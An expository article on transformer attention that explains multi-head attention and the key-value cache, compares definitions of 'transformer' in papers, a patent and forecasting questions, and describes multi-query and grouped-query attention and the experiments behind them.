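# Multi-query, grouped-query and latent attention, and how to define a transformer

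## Attention, heads and the key-value cache

A transformer is a neural network that processes a sequence, usually of pieces of text, and moves information between positions in the sequence through attention, a kind of weighted averaging. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the design for machine translation, and almost every large language model now in use descends from it. The original transformer computes attention in a particular way, called multi-head attention, and many definitions of "transformer" name this as the characteristic part. But multi-head attention takes up a lot of memory while a model generates text, so most current models use designs that need less. Whether the old definitions still fit depends on what exactly multi-head attention is and on what fills that memory.

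### The transformer block

Text enters the network as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. In Llama 3, Meta's family of language models (*The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, 2024), a token averages 3.94 characters of English. For each token, the network looks up a learned vector, which is a list of numbers whose length stays the same throughout the network. That length is 512 in the base version of the original transformer and 8,192 in Llama 3 70B, which has 70 billion parameters.

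The vectors then pass through a stack of blocks, which papers usually call layers. The blocks all have the same structure, but each has its own learned weights. Llama 3 70B has 80 blocks. Each block has two sub-layers. The attention sub-layer is the only part of the block that mixes information between positions. The feed-forward sub-layer works on every position separately. One matrix widens the vector (from 512 numbers to 2,048 in the 2017 model), a simple nonlinear function acts on each number, and a second matrix brings the vector back to its old width.

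Each of the two sub-layers adds its output to its input, so the result is $x + \mathrm{Sublayer}(x)$. This is called a residual connection. A normalisation step keeps the numbers in a workable range. After the last block, one more matrix turns the vector at each position into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and these scores become probabilities for the next token.

Attention alone ignores word order, because a weighted average does not depend on the order of its terms. The 2017 model therefore adds a position-dependent vector to each token's vector at the start. Llama 3 and many other models instead use rotary position embedding (RoPE), which *RoFormer* (Su, Lu and colleagues, 2021) introduced. With RoPE, the attention sub-layer rotates each query and key through angles proportional to its token's position before comparing them. The dot product of a query at position $m$ with a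 key at position $n$ then depends on position only through the difference $n-m$, as *Position Encoding in Transformers* (2026) shows in a short derivation.

### Softmax attention and its heads

For each token, the attention sub-layer computes three vectors by multiplying the token's current vector by three learned matrices. They are the query, the key and the value. To work out the new content for position $t$, the sub-layer takes the dot product of the query $q_t$ with the key $k_i$ of every position $i$ available to it, turns these scores into positive weights that sum to one, and averages the values $v_i$ with those weights:

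$$a_{t,i} = \frac{\exp\left(q_t \cdot k_i/\sqrt{d_k}\right)}{\sum_j \exp\left(q_t \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_k}\right)}, \qquad o_t = \sum_i a_{t,i}\, v_i$$

The softmax turns scores into weights. If three positions have scaled scores of 2, 1 and 0, their weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the output is the sum of the three value vectors multiplied by those weights. The scores are scaled by dividing them by $\sqrt{d_k}$, where $d_k$ is the number of entries in a key, because dot products of vectors with more entries tend to be larger. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that very large scores would push the softmax into a region where its gradient is almost zero, which makes training slow.

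With the queries, keys and values of all positions stacked as the rows of three matrices, the same computation fits on one line:

$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

A single computation of this kind gives each position one set of weights and so one average. A verb may need its subject from one place and its tense from another, and a single average blurs the two. Vaswani and colleagues gave this as their reason for running several attention computations, or heads, side by side. With $X$ for the matrix of token vectors and $H$ for the number of heads, multi-head self-attention is

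$$\mathrm{MultiHead}(X) = \mathrm{Concat}(\mathrm{head}_1,\dots,\mathrm{head}_H)\,W^O$$

$$\mathrm{head}_i = \mathrm{Attention}(XW_i^Q,\; XW_i^K,\; XW_i^V)$$

Each head $i$ has its own projection matrices $W_i^Q$, $W_i^K$ and $W_i^V$, and therefore its own queries, keys and values for every token. The output projection $W^O$ combines the heads' concatenated results into one vector of the model's usual width.

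Attention heads are narrow, which limits the computation they need. The 2017 base model has 8 heads of width 64, which add up to 512, the width of the token vector, so together they need about as much arithmetic as one full-width head. Llama 3 70B has 64 query heads of width 128, which also add up to the model's width of 8,192.

### Encoders, decoders and the causal mask

The original transformer has an encoder and a decoder, each a stack of six blocks. The encoder processes the source sentence, and each position in it can attend to every other position, before or after it. The decoder produces the translation. Its blocks have an extra attention sub-layer, cross-attention, which takes its queries from the decoder and its keys and values from the encoder's output.

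Later models often keep only one of the stacks, though Google's T5 kept both. BERT, which Google released in 2018, is encoder-only and turns a complete text into vectors useful for search or classification. OpenAI's GPT models and Llama are decoder-only, so they have no cross-attention. Most people now mean a decoder-only model when they say "large language model".

In a decoder's self-attention, each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions, because the model is meant to predict the next token and seeing later tokens would reveal it. The causal mask enforces this by setting the score of every later position to $-\infty$ before the softmax. Since $\exp(-\infty)$ is zero, those positions get no weight.

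### Training in parallel, generating one token at a time

During training the whole text already exists, so one pass over a 1,000-token passage can produce predictions at all 1,000 positions at once. The mask ensures that the prediction at position 400 depends only on the first 400 tokens. The work consists of large matrix multiplications, which run very efficiently on AI chips.

Generation loses most of this parallelism. The output at one position affects which token comes next, and that token is part of the input for the following step, so step 401 cannot begin until step 400 has finished (Shazeer, 2019, *Fast Transformer Decoding*). The user's prompt is an exception because all of it is available from the start. Engineers therefore divide running a model into two phases, "prefill", which processes the prompt in parallel, much as in training, and "decode", which adds tokens one by one (Ma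 and Patterson, 2026, *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*). When Shazeer timed a small translation model with multi-head attention, the encoder took 1.7 microseconds per token and the decoder took 46 on the same hardware.

Naive decoding would process the entire text so far to produce each new token. Generating 1,000 tokens from nothing would take 1 + 2 + … + 1,000 = 500,500 passes of a single token through the stack, almost all of them repeating earlier work. Under the causal mask, nothing at position 400 depends on position 401 or later, so its keys and values, in every block and every head, never change once computed. The network can therefore store and reuse them. Pope, Douglas and colleagues (2022), in *Efficiently Scaling Transformer Inference*, call this store the KV cache, for "key-value".

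With a cache, only the newest token goes through the stack at each decoding step. In each block, the attention sub-layer computes that token's query, key and value for every head, appends the key and value to the cache, compares the query with all the stored keys, and averages the stored values. The thousand tokens now take a thousand passes through the stack. The cache doesn't store old queries because no later position uses them. The cache only saves work. It isn't part of the formulas above, and in exact arithmetic it doesn't change the outputs.

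### How big the cache is

The size follows from what the cache holds: for every token, in every layer, one key and one value per head. Tan, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models*, set out the general formula, which for one token comes to

$$\text{bytes per token} = 2 \times L \times H_{kv} \times d_h \times s$$

The 2 stands for a key and a value, $L$ is the number of layers, $H_{kv}$ is the number of key-value heads, $d_h$ is the width of a head and $s$ is the number of bytes per stored number. In multi-head attention, $H_{kv}$ equals the number of heads. It has its own symbol because some other designs reduce it to save memory. The total grows in proportion to the length of the text.

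Take a model with the shape of Llama 3 70B: 80 layers, 64 heads of width 128, and 2 bytes per number, as in the common BF16 format. (The real model shares keys and values between heads and so stores less.) Under multi-head attention, each token would need

$$2 \times 80 \times 64 \times 128 \times 2 = 2{,}621{,}440 \text{ bytes}$$

which is exactly 2.5 MiB, a MiB being 1,048,576 bytes. That is the price of remembering about four characters of English.

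For a text of 128,000 tokens, or roughly half a million characters, the cache takes up 335.5 GB (312.5 GiB). The model's weights take up another 140 GB, according to Singh (2026) in *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall*. An H100, a widely used Nvidia chip for AI, has 80 GB of memory, so the cache for a single conversation of this length would fill more than four of them, not counting the weights. Models of other shapes can have similarly large caches. Pope and colleagues describe a multi-head model with over 500 billion parameters that serves 512 sequences of 2,048 tokens each. Its cache totals 3 TB, or just under 3 MB per token, and is three times the size of the weights.

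### Why reading the cache limits speed

The cache is difficult to move as well as to store. At every decoding step, the chip must move the whole cache from its main memory to its arithmetic units, because the new query must be compared with every stored key. Each stored number takes up 2 bytes and is used in only one multiplication and one addition, so the chip performs only one operation per byte read.

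An H100 can perform about 989 trillion operations a second in this format and read 3.35 trillion bytes a second, so it needs about 295 operations per byte read to keep its arithmetic units busy. In the 128,000-token example, reading 335.5 GB at that rate takes a tenth of a second, while the arithmetic takes about a third of a millisecond, so the arithmetic units are idle for nearly all of the step. Splitting the work across five chips would cut both times to a fifth and leave their ratio unchanged.

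Shazeer had worked out the general pattern in 2019. Suppose a chip handles $b$ sequences of $n$ tokens each, in a model of width $d$ with heads of width $k$. When all positions run in parallel, as in training, the ratio of memory accesses to arithmetic operations is of the order of

$$\frac{1}{k} + \frac{1}{bn}$$

which is tiny, because each number that the chip fetches serves many positions. In step-by-step generation the ratio becomes

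$$\frac{n}{d} + \frac{1}{b}$$

and it approaches one when the text is about as long as the model is wide, or when there is only one sequence. The term $1/b$ comes from the weights, and it has an easy remedy: process more users' requests together, so that one reading of the weights serves them all. The term $n/d$ comes from the keys and values, and larger batches do nothing for it. Every sequence has its own cache, so a second user doubles the reading along with the arithmetic. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) draws the same conclusion for current chips: attention during generation stays limited by memory bandwidth at any batch size.

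For short texts and few users, the weights still account for most of the traffic. Singh derives the point at which the cache overtakes them. With 140 GB of weights and 2.5 MiB of cache per token, that point is a total of about 53,000 cached tokens, which could be one very long conversation or 32 conversations of about 1,700 tokens each. A busy commercial service would easily exceed that.

Measurements support the view that memory traffic limits decoding, but the time for a step is not simply bytes divided by bandwidth. Zadouri, Strauss and Dao (2025), in *Hardware-Efficient Attention for Fast Decoding*, report that chip utilization under multi-head attention can fall as low as 7% during decoding. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) timed models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, one sequence at a time, on four Nvidia chips. The L4, a slow and cheap chip, reached about 81% of its peak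 memory bandwidth, while the H100 reached only 27%, so moving from the L4 to the H100 brings only about a third of the speed-up that the simple calculation predicts. Those tests used texts of at most 16,384 tokens, and at those model sizes and lengths the weights make up most of the traffic. The results show that the formula is unreliable for predicting exact speeds, but they give no reason to think that arithmetic is the bottleneck.

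Newer hardware has so far made the imbalance worse. Ma and Patterson find that from 2012 to 2022, the rate of 64-bit arithmetic on Nvidia's chips rose 80-fold while memory bandwidth rose 17-fold. They expect the gap to keep widening.

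## Definitions of the transformer that list its parts

A model with a slimmed-down attention layer is a transformer only if the definition of "transformer" allows that change. People have written such definitions to explain the architecture, to settle bets and, in one case, to claim a patent, and the wording varies a great deal. It helps to separate necessary conditions, which every transformer meets, from sufficient conditions, which only transformers meet. A keyboard is necessary for a piano but not sufficient, because an organ has one too.

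### Lists of required parts

Encyclopedias usually define transformers as a family of neural network architectures based on the multi-head attention mechanism. This is a component-list definition, which identifies an architecture by the parts it must contain, and here the list has only one entry. Multi-head attention is clearly necessary, but whether it is sufficient depends on how one reads "based on". A recurrent neural network reads tokens in order and carries a running summary from each step to the next. If someone added a single multi-head attention layer to one, it would contain the required part, but few people would say the network was based on multi-head attention.

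"Attention Is All You Need" describes its model in two ways that don't quite match. The abstract describes it partly by what it lacks, as "based solely on attention mechanisms" with no recurrence and no convolution (a layer that combines each position with its near neighbours). The body of the paper lists the model's parts: stacks of multi-head attention and feed-forward sub-layers, residual connections, layer normalisation and positional encodings. "Solely" can't be literal, since the feed-forward sub-layers contain no attention, and the paper notes that they can be described as convolutions of width 1. Vaswani and colleagues also didn't treat every part as fixed. They found that learned position vectors worked almost exactly as well as the sine and cosine patterns they chose, and they planned to try restricting attention to a neighbourhood around each position. They were describing one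 model, and had no reason in 2017 to define the limits of a family of models.

*Formal Algorithms for Transformers* (Phuong and Hutter, 2022) loosely defines transformers as deep feed-forward neural networks with an attention mechanism. It also describes them very strictly in pseudocode, a program in mathematical notation for people to read. The pseudocode for a decoder-only model is eleven lines long and calls an attention routine that follows the 2017 formula, with separate query, key and value matrices for every head.

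The eleven lines of pseudocode describe GPT-2. They would be far too narrow as a definition of all transformers, and Phuong and Hutter don't use them as one. They call GPT-3 a transformer although it replaces the dense attention with a sparse version, in which each token uses only part of the context. They also count DeepMind's Gopher as one, although its normalisation step and positional embeddings are different. They invite other researchers to copy the pseudocode and adapt it to new variants. So matching the pseudocode is sufficient but not necessary for being a transformer, and they give no rule for how much an adaptation can change.

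One list of the transformer's parts has legal force because it is in a US patent, *Attention-Based Sequence Transduction Neural Networks* (Shazeer, Gomez and colleagues, 2020). Google obtained the patent in 2020, and the inventors are the eight people who wrote the 2017 paper. The numbered claims at the end of a patent define what its owner can stop others from making or using. An independent claim stands alone, while a dependent claim adds parts to an earlier claim. A product infringes a claim only if it has every element in the claim, or something that a US court accepts as equivalent.

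The independent claims (1, 17 and 18) require only a decoder that produces an output sequence step by step and has one or more subnetworks, each with a self-attention sub-layer. That sub-layer derives a query from one position and keys and values from the positions so far, then uses them to update the position the query came from. Dependent claims add positional embeddings (claim 3), feed-forward layers (claim 4), residual connections (claim 6), and several attention layers side by side, each with its own learned query, key and value transformations (claims 8 and 13). Claim 13 as printed has the value transformation generate a "key", apparently a slip. The independent claims mention neither an encoder nor a number of heads, and no claim uses the word "transformer".

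The list is short because a competitor can avoid infringing the patent by leaving out any one required part. It can't be too short, though, because a claim that also covers earlier inventions is invalid. The patent's description is also looser than the 2017 abstract. In the description, the network lacks recurrent and convolutional layers only "in some cases", whereas the abstract, written by the same eight people, excludes recurrence. The claims are a poor guide to what researchers mean by "transformer", but they show that the inventors could describe the core of their idea without multiple heads.

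### Lists with permitted variations

A list of parts alone can't settle a bet on the future of transformers, because the winning model is sure to differ from the 2017 one in some part. Many such bets are on Manifold, a prediction market where users trade, mostly in play money, on questions that other users write. The writer of a question sets its rules and normally decides the outcome.

The forecaster Matthew Barnett wrote one of the most detailed sets of rules, for Manifold's *Will the most capable, public multimodal model at the end of 2027*. The question is whether that model will have a "transformer-like architecture". Barnett first requires an encoder, a decoder or both, with multi-head self-attention, position-wise feed-forward networks and positional encoding. Then come permitted-variation clauses, which set out the changes to those parts that he still allows:

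- **Attention:** sparse, low-rank or kernelised approximations that keep "a similar mathematical form", and variations in the multi-head mechanism such as dynamic weights.
- **Encoder and decoder:** removal of either one, extra memory or recurrent connections, convolutions in place of fully connected layers, and recurrent or convolutional layers in combination with self-attention.
- **Smaller changes:** other activation functions, normalisation methods, connections between layers, positional encodings or training algorithms.
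- **Additions:** external tools, search or retrieval.

Barnett allows any combination of these changes, so an architecture qualifies if a series of them can produce it from a design with the three required parts. This makes the required parts less necessary than they look. For example, Barnett permits replacing the position-wise feed-forward network, which handles each position separately, with a depthwise convolution, which combines neighbouring positions. He also permits pointwise convolutions, but these are equivalent to the feed-forward layer. On a strict reading, positional encoding is still necessary, because Barnett allows other methods of encoding position but does not mention leaving it out.

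The clauses still require judgement. Most of the lists are examples, introduced by "such as" or "including but not limited to", so somebody must decide whether an unlisted change is similar enough to the listed ones. The smaller changes also must not "fundamentally alter the core components", but the clauses include no test for this. Barnett alone decides which model is the most capable, and the question stays open until information about that model's architecture is available.

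Manifold's *Will the first robotic AGI be developed using a transformer-like architecture?* has nearly the same clauses but bases the outcome on "credible reports or academic publications". Both sets of rules apply to the architecture that a model has "at its core". A commenter objected that a system could contain several transformers alongside other components and have no meaningful core. The objection is fair, and it applies to any definition that lists parts, not only Barnett's, because in a large system it may not be obvious what the listed parts should belong to.

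The rules of Manifold's *When will a non-Transformer model become the top open source LLM?* list changes that are too small to make a model a non-transformer, rather than parts that a transformer must have. These changes include new activation functions, extra dense layers, minor changes to how attention is computed and, unusually, changes to the number of "heads/keys/queries". The only change explicitly described as large enough is applying attention to something other than pairs of positions. For cases in between, the only rule is that a model remains a transformer if Wikipedia still categorises it as one, which leaves the hard cases to Wikipedia's editors.

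A fourth approach is to require one part and specify its role. Under the rules of Manifold's *Will the first AGI be a transformer model?*, self-attention must be the main way information moves between positions. Feed-forward layers and positional encodings are not part of the criteria. Softmax attention counts, as do linear attention, which drops the softmax, and other direct variants. A hybrid model, which combines attention layers with recurrent or state-space layers (which, like recurrent layers, carry a fixed-size summary forward), counts only if attention accounts for more than half of the mixing between tokens, as measured by the number of parameters in the relevant layers.

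That number is easy to compute, but it is a strange measure of mixing. In a hybrid with equal numbers of attention and state-space layers and token vectors of width $d$, a standard multi-head attention layer has $4d^2$ parameters, with $d^2$ in each of the query, key, value and output matrices. If each state-space layer has $3d^2$ parameters, attention has 57% of the total, and the model counts as a transformer. If every eight heads instead share one set of keys and values, as in some models to save memory, the key and value matrices shrink to $d^2/8$ each and the attention layer has only $2.25d^2$ parameters. Attention's share then falls to 43%, and the model no longer counts as a transformer, even though attention does the same job in the same layers.

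If the public information doesn't settle the matter, the rules fall back on what the developers call their own model.

### Tests of similarity

Other people name a reference example instead of listing parts, and leave a judge to decide whether a new model is close enough to it. The AI researcher Leo Gao did this in the Manifold question *Will Transformer based architectures still be SOTA for language modelling by 2026?* ("SOTA" means state of the art). The answer is yes if the best language model's architecture is "still recognizable as a transformer with modifications", and no if it differs from transformers at least as much as transformers differ from recurrent networks.

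Gao's yardstick is helpful because everyone in the field knows how transformers differ from recurrent networks. But each half of the rule gives only a sufficient condition for its verdict, and some models might meet neither. For example, an architecture could be too strange to recognise as a modified transformer and still be closer to one than a recurrent network is. Gao reserves the right to use his judgement when it is unclear which model is best, and would resolve a tie in favour of transformers, but this doesn't help decide what a transformer is. In the comments, traders asked whether he would count Mamba (a well-known state-space model), Stanford's Monarch Mixer or an auto-regressive diffusion model as a transformer.

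Manifold's *Will we still use (slight modifications of) transformer-based LLMs we currently use*, based on a question by the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini, adds an imaginary judge from 2017, who would recognise the core idea of Llama 3. The writer will decide in the same way whether the best model of 2027 or 2030 is recognisable as an improved Llama. Using Llama 3 as the reference point makes the test more forgiving, because Llama 3 already includes the changes made between 2017 and 2024. The writer also excludes diffusion models, state-space models and other models "that are not transformers", but the last exclusion is circular.

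The best-known bet, between the machine-learning researchers Sasha Rush and Jonathan Frankle, is also the least detailed. It falls due on 1 January 2027. The proposition, as quoted in Manifold's *Is attention all you need?*, is that on that day a "Transformer-like model" will still hold the state of the art in most benchmarked language tasks. A trader on that market complained that the wager's web page had no details and asked whether mixture-of-experts models count. These models pass each token through only a few of many alternative sub-networks, called experts. Another trader reported Rush's answer that the model is a transformer as long as the expert is one.

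Taken literally, this answer fails for most mixture-of-experts language models, where each expert is only a feed-forward network and contains no attention. Rush presumably meant that adding experts to a transformer doesn't stop it from being one. The rules of the Manifold question on the first AGI contain a similar slip, a clause that accepts mixture-of-experts models if the experts use attention. That clause is only a sufficient condition, and the question, unlike the wager, also has a general rule about mixing between tokens that these models satisfy, so the slip does no harm there.

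This doesn't mean that Rush and Frankle were careless. Rush called the bet "off-hand" in the abstract of *Do we need Attention?*, a 2023 talk at the MLSys conference, and described self-attention as the "central routing component" of transformers. The talk was about replacing that component, which suggests that the bet was really about whether attention would survive. "Transformer-like" is a loose term, but that causes no problem as long as every likely winner is either clearly transformer-like or clearly not.

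The forecasting site Metaculus has a question that is almost a copy of the wager. In *Will transformer models be the state-of-the-art on most natural language processing benchmarks*, the users will_aldred and elifland gave the same date but wrote "transformer models" instead of "Transformer-like". Twenty forecasters put the probability at 98%, so they evidently didn't expect the choice of words to matter much. Barnett's older Metaculus question, *Will transformer derived architectures still be state of the art* (2020), used "derived", which refers to ancestry. A definition based on ancestry would disagree with one based on parts if a long series of small changes produced a descendant that shares no part with the original, or if a team that had never heard of transformers invented something identical, as could in principle happen.

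### Hybrids and the purpose of a rule

Whether a hybrid model counts as a transformer depends on what the rule's writer wants to find out. Manifold's *Will transformer architectures lose their dominant position in deep learning before 2028?* is about whether something else is taking over, so hybrids with transformer components do not count as a loss for transformers. Manifold's *Will there be a significant advancement in frontier AI model architecture* is about novelty, so a "significant fusion" of a transformer with other components counts as a different architecture. Barnett's Manifold rules allow any share of recurrent layers in combination with self-attention. The same hybrid could count as a transformer for one purpose and not for another, without either writer being wrong.

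An earlier wording of Manifold's novelty question, *Significant advancement in frontier AI model architecture by 2027?*, required a qualifying model to be meaningfully different from "a transformer" and gave diffusion-based language models as an example. But a diffusion model, which refines a whole passage over several rounds instead of writing it token by token, can have an ordinary transformer inside, so the example could conflict with the rule. The later version uses "auto-regressive transformer", meaning one that generates each token from those before it. This removes the conflict by adding a condition about how the model produces text, which no list of layers would include.

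### Why people prefer lists

If a definition lists the transformer's parts, two people who disagree about a model can often settle the matter by checking its code, without relying on anyone's sense of what is "recognisable". Suppose a model has token vectors of 512 numbers and eight heads of width 64. If each head has its own key matrix, the eight matrices together have 512 × 512 entries. If the published weights contain only a 512 × 64 key matrix, all the heads share it.

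Phuong and Hutter wanted this kind of precision for other reasons. They complained that researchers often described a change to an existing model in a few lines of prose, when the original model had no precise description either. They wrote about 50 lines of pseudocode covering the network, its training and its use, whereas real implementations run to thousands of lines. Researchers can use the pseudocode to build a model from scratch, and theorists can prove things about it. Writing pseudocode from existing code can also reveal errors, as it did in an earlier project that Hutter worked on.

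Checking code against a formula is still fiddly. In Potts's *Podcast episode* (2022), Rush called multi-head attention a famous example of a formula that people get wrong when they code it. The matrices have so many symmetries that a program with two dimensions swapped may run without an error. For example, if a passage is 64 tokens long and each head is 64 wide, the key matrix is square and can be multiplied with or without being transposed. Rush nevertheless preferred mathematics to code for specifying models in papers, because code goes out of date and brings in design decisions from the software library.

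The bigger limitation is that companies rarely publish the full architecture of their most capable models, the ones most of the bets are about. Without those details, a precise list of parts is no easier to apply than a vague one. Barnett proposes waiting for the information, which may never come. Falling back on the developers' own label gives an answer immediately, but it makes no use of the list.

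No definition, patent claim or forecasting question described above includes the key-value cache, so people who write definitions of the transformer seem rarely to identify it by its cache. The reason may be that the cache only saves repeated work. A program that followed Phuong and Hutter's eleven lines of pseudocode exactly would have no cache and would still be GPT-2.

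## Sharing keys and values between heads: multi-query and grouped-query attention

The formula for the size of the cache shows several ways to save memory. Using fewer layers or narrower heads would weaken the model, and storing each number in fewer bytes reduces its precision. Reducing the number of key-value heads, $H_{kv}$, is more attractive because the attention formula works just as well when several queries are compared with the same keys. In multi-query attention (MQA), all the query heads in a layer share one key head and one value head. In grouped-query attention (GQA), the query heads form groups, and each group has its own key head and value head. Llama 3 and many other open models use GQA.

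### One set of keys and values

Shazeer proposed MQA in 2019 and described it as a deletion. His code for multi-head attention labels the dimensions of each array with letters, and "h" stands for the heads. Deleting the "h" from the keys, the values and the matrices that produce them turns the program into MQA. The queries and the output projection keep theirs. In the notation used earlier for multi-head attention, a head becomes

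$$\mathrm{head}_i = \mathrm{Attention}(XW_i^Q,\; XW^K,\; XW^V)$$

and the only change is that $W^K$ and $W^V$ have lost the subscript $i$. (Whether the result still deserves the name "multi-head" is a separate question.)

The heads can still do different jobs because each has its own query, and so its own attention weights over the shared keys. But they lose their separate views of each token. In a model with the shape of Llama 3 70B, a token's vector has 8,192 numbers and a key has only 128. Under multi-head attention, each of the 64 heads condenses the vector in its own way and can keep the information that is useful for its own queries. With MQA, all the heads match their queries against the same 128-number key and retrieve content from the same 128-number value. The output projection compensates a little because it has a separate block of weights for each head, so the layer can treat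 the same content differently depending on which head retrieved it.

The saving in memory traffic follows from Shazeer's earlier analysis. Suppose a layer of width $d$ with $H$ heads generates $n$ tokens for each of $b$ sequences. Under multi-head attention, the chip reads on the order of $bn^2d$ numbers from the cache over the whole run, because each step reads all the keys and values so far and the widths of the heads add up to $d$. With a single key-value head of width $d/H$, this falls to $bn^2d/H$. The arithmetic stays at the order of $bnd^2$, since every query still has to meet every key. The ratio of memory accesses to operations was $n/d + 1/b$, and it becomes

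$$\frac{1}{d} + \frac{n}{dH} + \frac{1}{b}$$

The cache term is smaller by a factor of $H$. The new term, $1/d$, comes from the layer's inputs, queries and outputs, and is negligible in practice.

With MQA and 64 query heads, the chip can use each key 64 times before discarding it, provided that the software keeps the key close to the arithmetic units. That gives about 64 operations per byte instead of one. An H100 needs about 295, so memory traffic is still the bottleneck, but a much less severe one.

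### The 2019 experiments

Shazeer tested MQA on English-to-German translation with an encoder-decoder transformer of 211 million parameters. It had six layers in each stack, a width of 1,024 and eight heads of width 128. He used MQA in all 18 attention sub-layers, including the encoder's and the cross-attention. This removed about 33 million parameters, so he widened the 12 feed-forward sub-layers from 4,096 to 5,440, which added exactly the same number back. He also trained decoder-only language models of 192 million parameters on a standard collection of a billion words.

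A simpler way to shrink the cache than MQA is to keep multi-head attention and use fewer or narrower heads. To compare this approach with MQA, Shazeer trained four such models for each task, again with wider feed-forward sub-layers to keep the parameter count equal. All four cache exactly as much per token as the MQA model, which makes this comparison the most informative part of the paper.

| Attention | Query heads × width | Numbers cached per token and self-attention layer | Translation (BLEU) | Language model (perplexity) |
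|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-head | 8 × 128 | 2,048 | 26.7 | 29.9 |
| Multi-query | 8 × 128 | 256 | 26.5 | 30.2 |
| Multi-head | 1 × 128 | 256 | 25.8 | 31.2 |
| Multi-head | 2 × 64 | 256 | 26.2 | 31.1 |
| Multi-head | 4 × 32 | 256 | 26.1 | 31.0 |
| Multi-head | 8 × 16 | 256 | 25.8 | 30.9 |

BLEU measures the overlap between a translation and a human reference, and higher is better. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next word, and lower is better. A perplexity of 30 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between 30 equally likely words. These scores come from development data, which researchers use to compare models during a project. On the separate test data, MQA scored 0.2 BLEU lower with the simplest decoding method and 0.1 higher with a more thorough one, so the loss in translation quality is barely detectable.

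The multi-head models with fewer or narrower heads do worse than MQA on both tasks, although their caches are the same size. The number of queries must therefore matter separately from the amount of stored information. MQA compares eight full-width queries with each key, whereas those models have either fewer queries or much narrower ones. Keeping all eight queries doesn't enlarge the cache, because the cache doesn't store queries.

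Later work gives some support to the idea that several searches are better than one. *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* (2025) tested a small transformer on a retrieval task that never required looking at more than one position at a time. Splitting a fixed total key width over several heads still gave clearly higher accuracy than using one wide head, and four or eight heads usually worked best. Too many heads could lower accuracy when the total width was very small. Similarly, in Shazeer's translation results, two heads of width 64 did better than either one head of width 128 or eight of width 16, though his language models improved slightly with every split.

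Decoding became much faster. On a Google TPU v2 AI chip processing 1,024 sentences in parallel, the decoder's time per token fell from 46 microseconds to 3.8. The encoder's time fell only from 1.7 to 1.5, and training time hardly changed (13.2 against 13.0). With beam search, which keeps several candidate translations in play, decoding time fell from 203 microseconds to 32.

The smaller cache explains only part of the twelvefold speed-up in ordinary decoding. MQA cuts the cache by a factor of eight, which alone could make decoding at most eight times faster. Shazeer doesn't explain the rest. He also tried restricting the decoder's self-attention to the latest 32 positions, which cut the multi-head model's decoding time to 23 microseconds. Combining the restriction with MQA cut it further, to 3.3 microseconds, though most of the speed-up came from MQA.

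### Groups of heads

Google used MQA in PaLM, a large language model from 2022, but many other models, including T5 and the first Llama, kept multi-head attention. Ainslie, Lee-Thorp and colleagues (2023), in *GQA*, proposed a compromise. They divide the $H$ query heads into $G$ groups and give each group one key head and one value head. If $g(i)$ is the group that head $i$ belongs to, then

$$\mathrm{head}_i = \mathrm{Attention}(XW_i^Q,\; XW_{g(i)}^K,\; XW_{g(i)}^V)$$

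With 64 query heads and eight groups, heads 1 to 8 share the first set of keys and values, heads 9 to 16 share the second, and so on. The cache is then eight times smaller than under multi-head attention. GQA with one group is the same as MQA, and GQA with as many groups as heads is the same as multi-head attention. Another Google researcher, Markus Rabe, had developed the same design independently.

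The scheme can be generalised further by letting the number of key heads differ from the number of value heads. *Sigma* (2025) presents a language model with separate settings for the two, and treats multi-head attention, MQA and GQA as special cases in which they are equal. The model reduces the keys more than the values.

Ainslie and colleagues expected GQA to suit large models for several reasons. Large models usually have more heads, so MQA discards a larger share of the key-value heads as models grow. It discards seven of eight in Shazeer's translation model, but would discard 127 of 128 in the largest Llama 3. With GQA, a designer can keep the proportion constant. Larger models also have less need for a drastic cut, because the cache grows roughly in proportion to a model's width, while parameters and arithmetic grow with the square of the width.

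GQA also has a practical advantage over MQA when a model is split over several chips. The usual method divides the heads among the chips, so with 64 query heads and eight chips, each chip handles eight query heads. If GQA uses eight key-value heads, each chip stores one of them. MQA has only one key-value head, but all eight chips need it, so each stores a copy. Each chip then holds as much cache as it would under GQA, so removing the other seven key-value heads saves no memory on any chip. Engineers can avoid the copies by giving each chip different conversations instead of different heads, but this doesn't help with a single long conversation.

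### Converting a trained model

Training a large model is expensive, so Ainslie and colleagues looked for a way to convert existing multi-head models. Their method has two steps. First, they average the key matrices of all the heads in a group, and do the same with the value matrices:

$$W_g^K = \frac{1}{|g|}\sum_{i \in g} W_i^K, \qquad W_g^V = \frac{1}{|g|}\sum_{i \in g} W_i^V$$

Here $|g|$ is the number of heads in the group. Each key is the product of a token vector and one of these matrices, so the new key for each token is the average of the old ones. Averaging worked better than keeping the first head and discarding the others, which worked better than starting from random matrices. We would expect this order, because each method preserves less of the original model than the one before it.

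The converted model still has queries that it learned to match against the old keys. The second step is uptraining, which briefly continues the original training so that the rest of the network can adapt. Ainslie and colleagues used 5% of the original number of steps. For T5-XXL, the largest version of Google's T5, this took about 600 chip-days on TPU v3 hardware, which implies roughly 12,000 for the original training. A GQA model performed reasonably before uptraining, but an MQA model needed some uptraining to be useful. Both benefited from 5%, and increasing this to 10% added little.

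They converted only the decoder's self-attention and cross-attention, because the encoder processes its tokens in parallel and benefits less. They then fine-tuned the models on five summarisation tasks, one translation task and one question-answering task. The scores are averages over all seven tasks, and the times are per example per TPU v4 chip.

| Model | Average score | Seconds per example |
|---|---|---|
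| T5-Large, multi-head | 46.0 | 0.37 |
| T5-XXL, multi-head | 47.2 | 1.51 |
| T5-XXL, multi-query | 46.6 | 0.24 |
| T5-XXL, grouped-query (8 groups) | 47.1 | 0.28 |

MQA made the XXL model about six times faster and lowered its score by 0.6 points. GQA with eight groups recovered 0.5 of those points but took 0.04 seconds longer than MQA. Both converted XXL models were faster than the much smaller T5-Large and also scored higher. Ainslie and colleagues chose eight groups after timing different numbers. Going from one group to eight slowed generation only modestly, and adding more groups beyond that slowed it more steeply.

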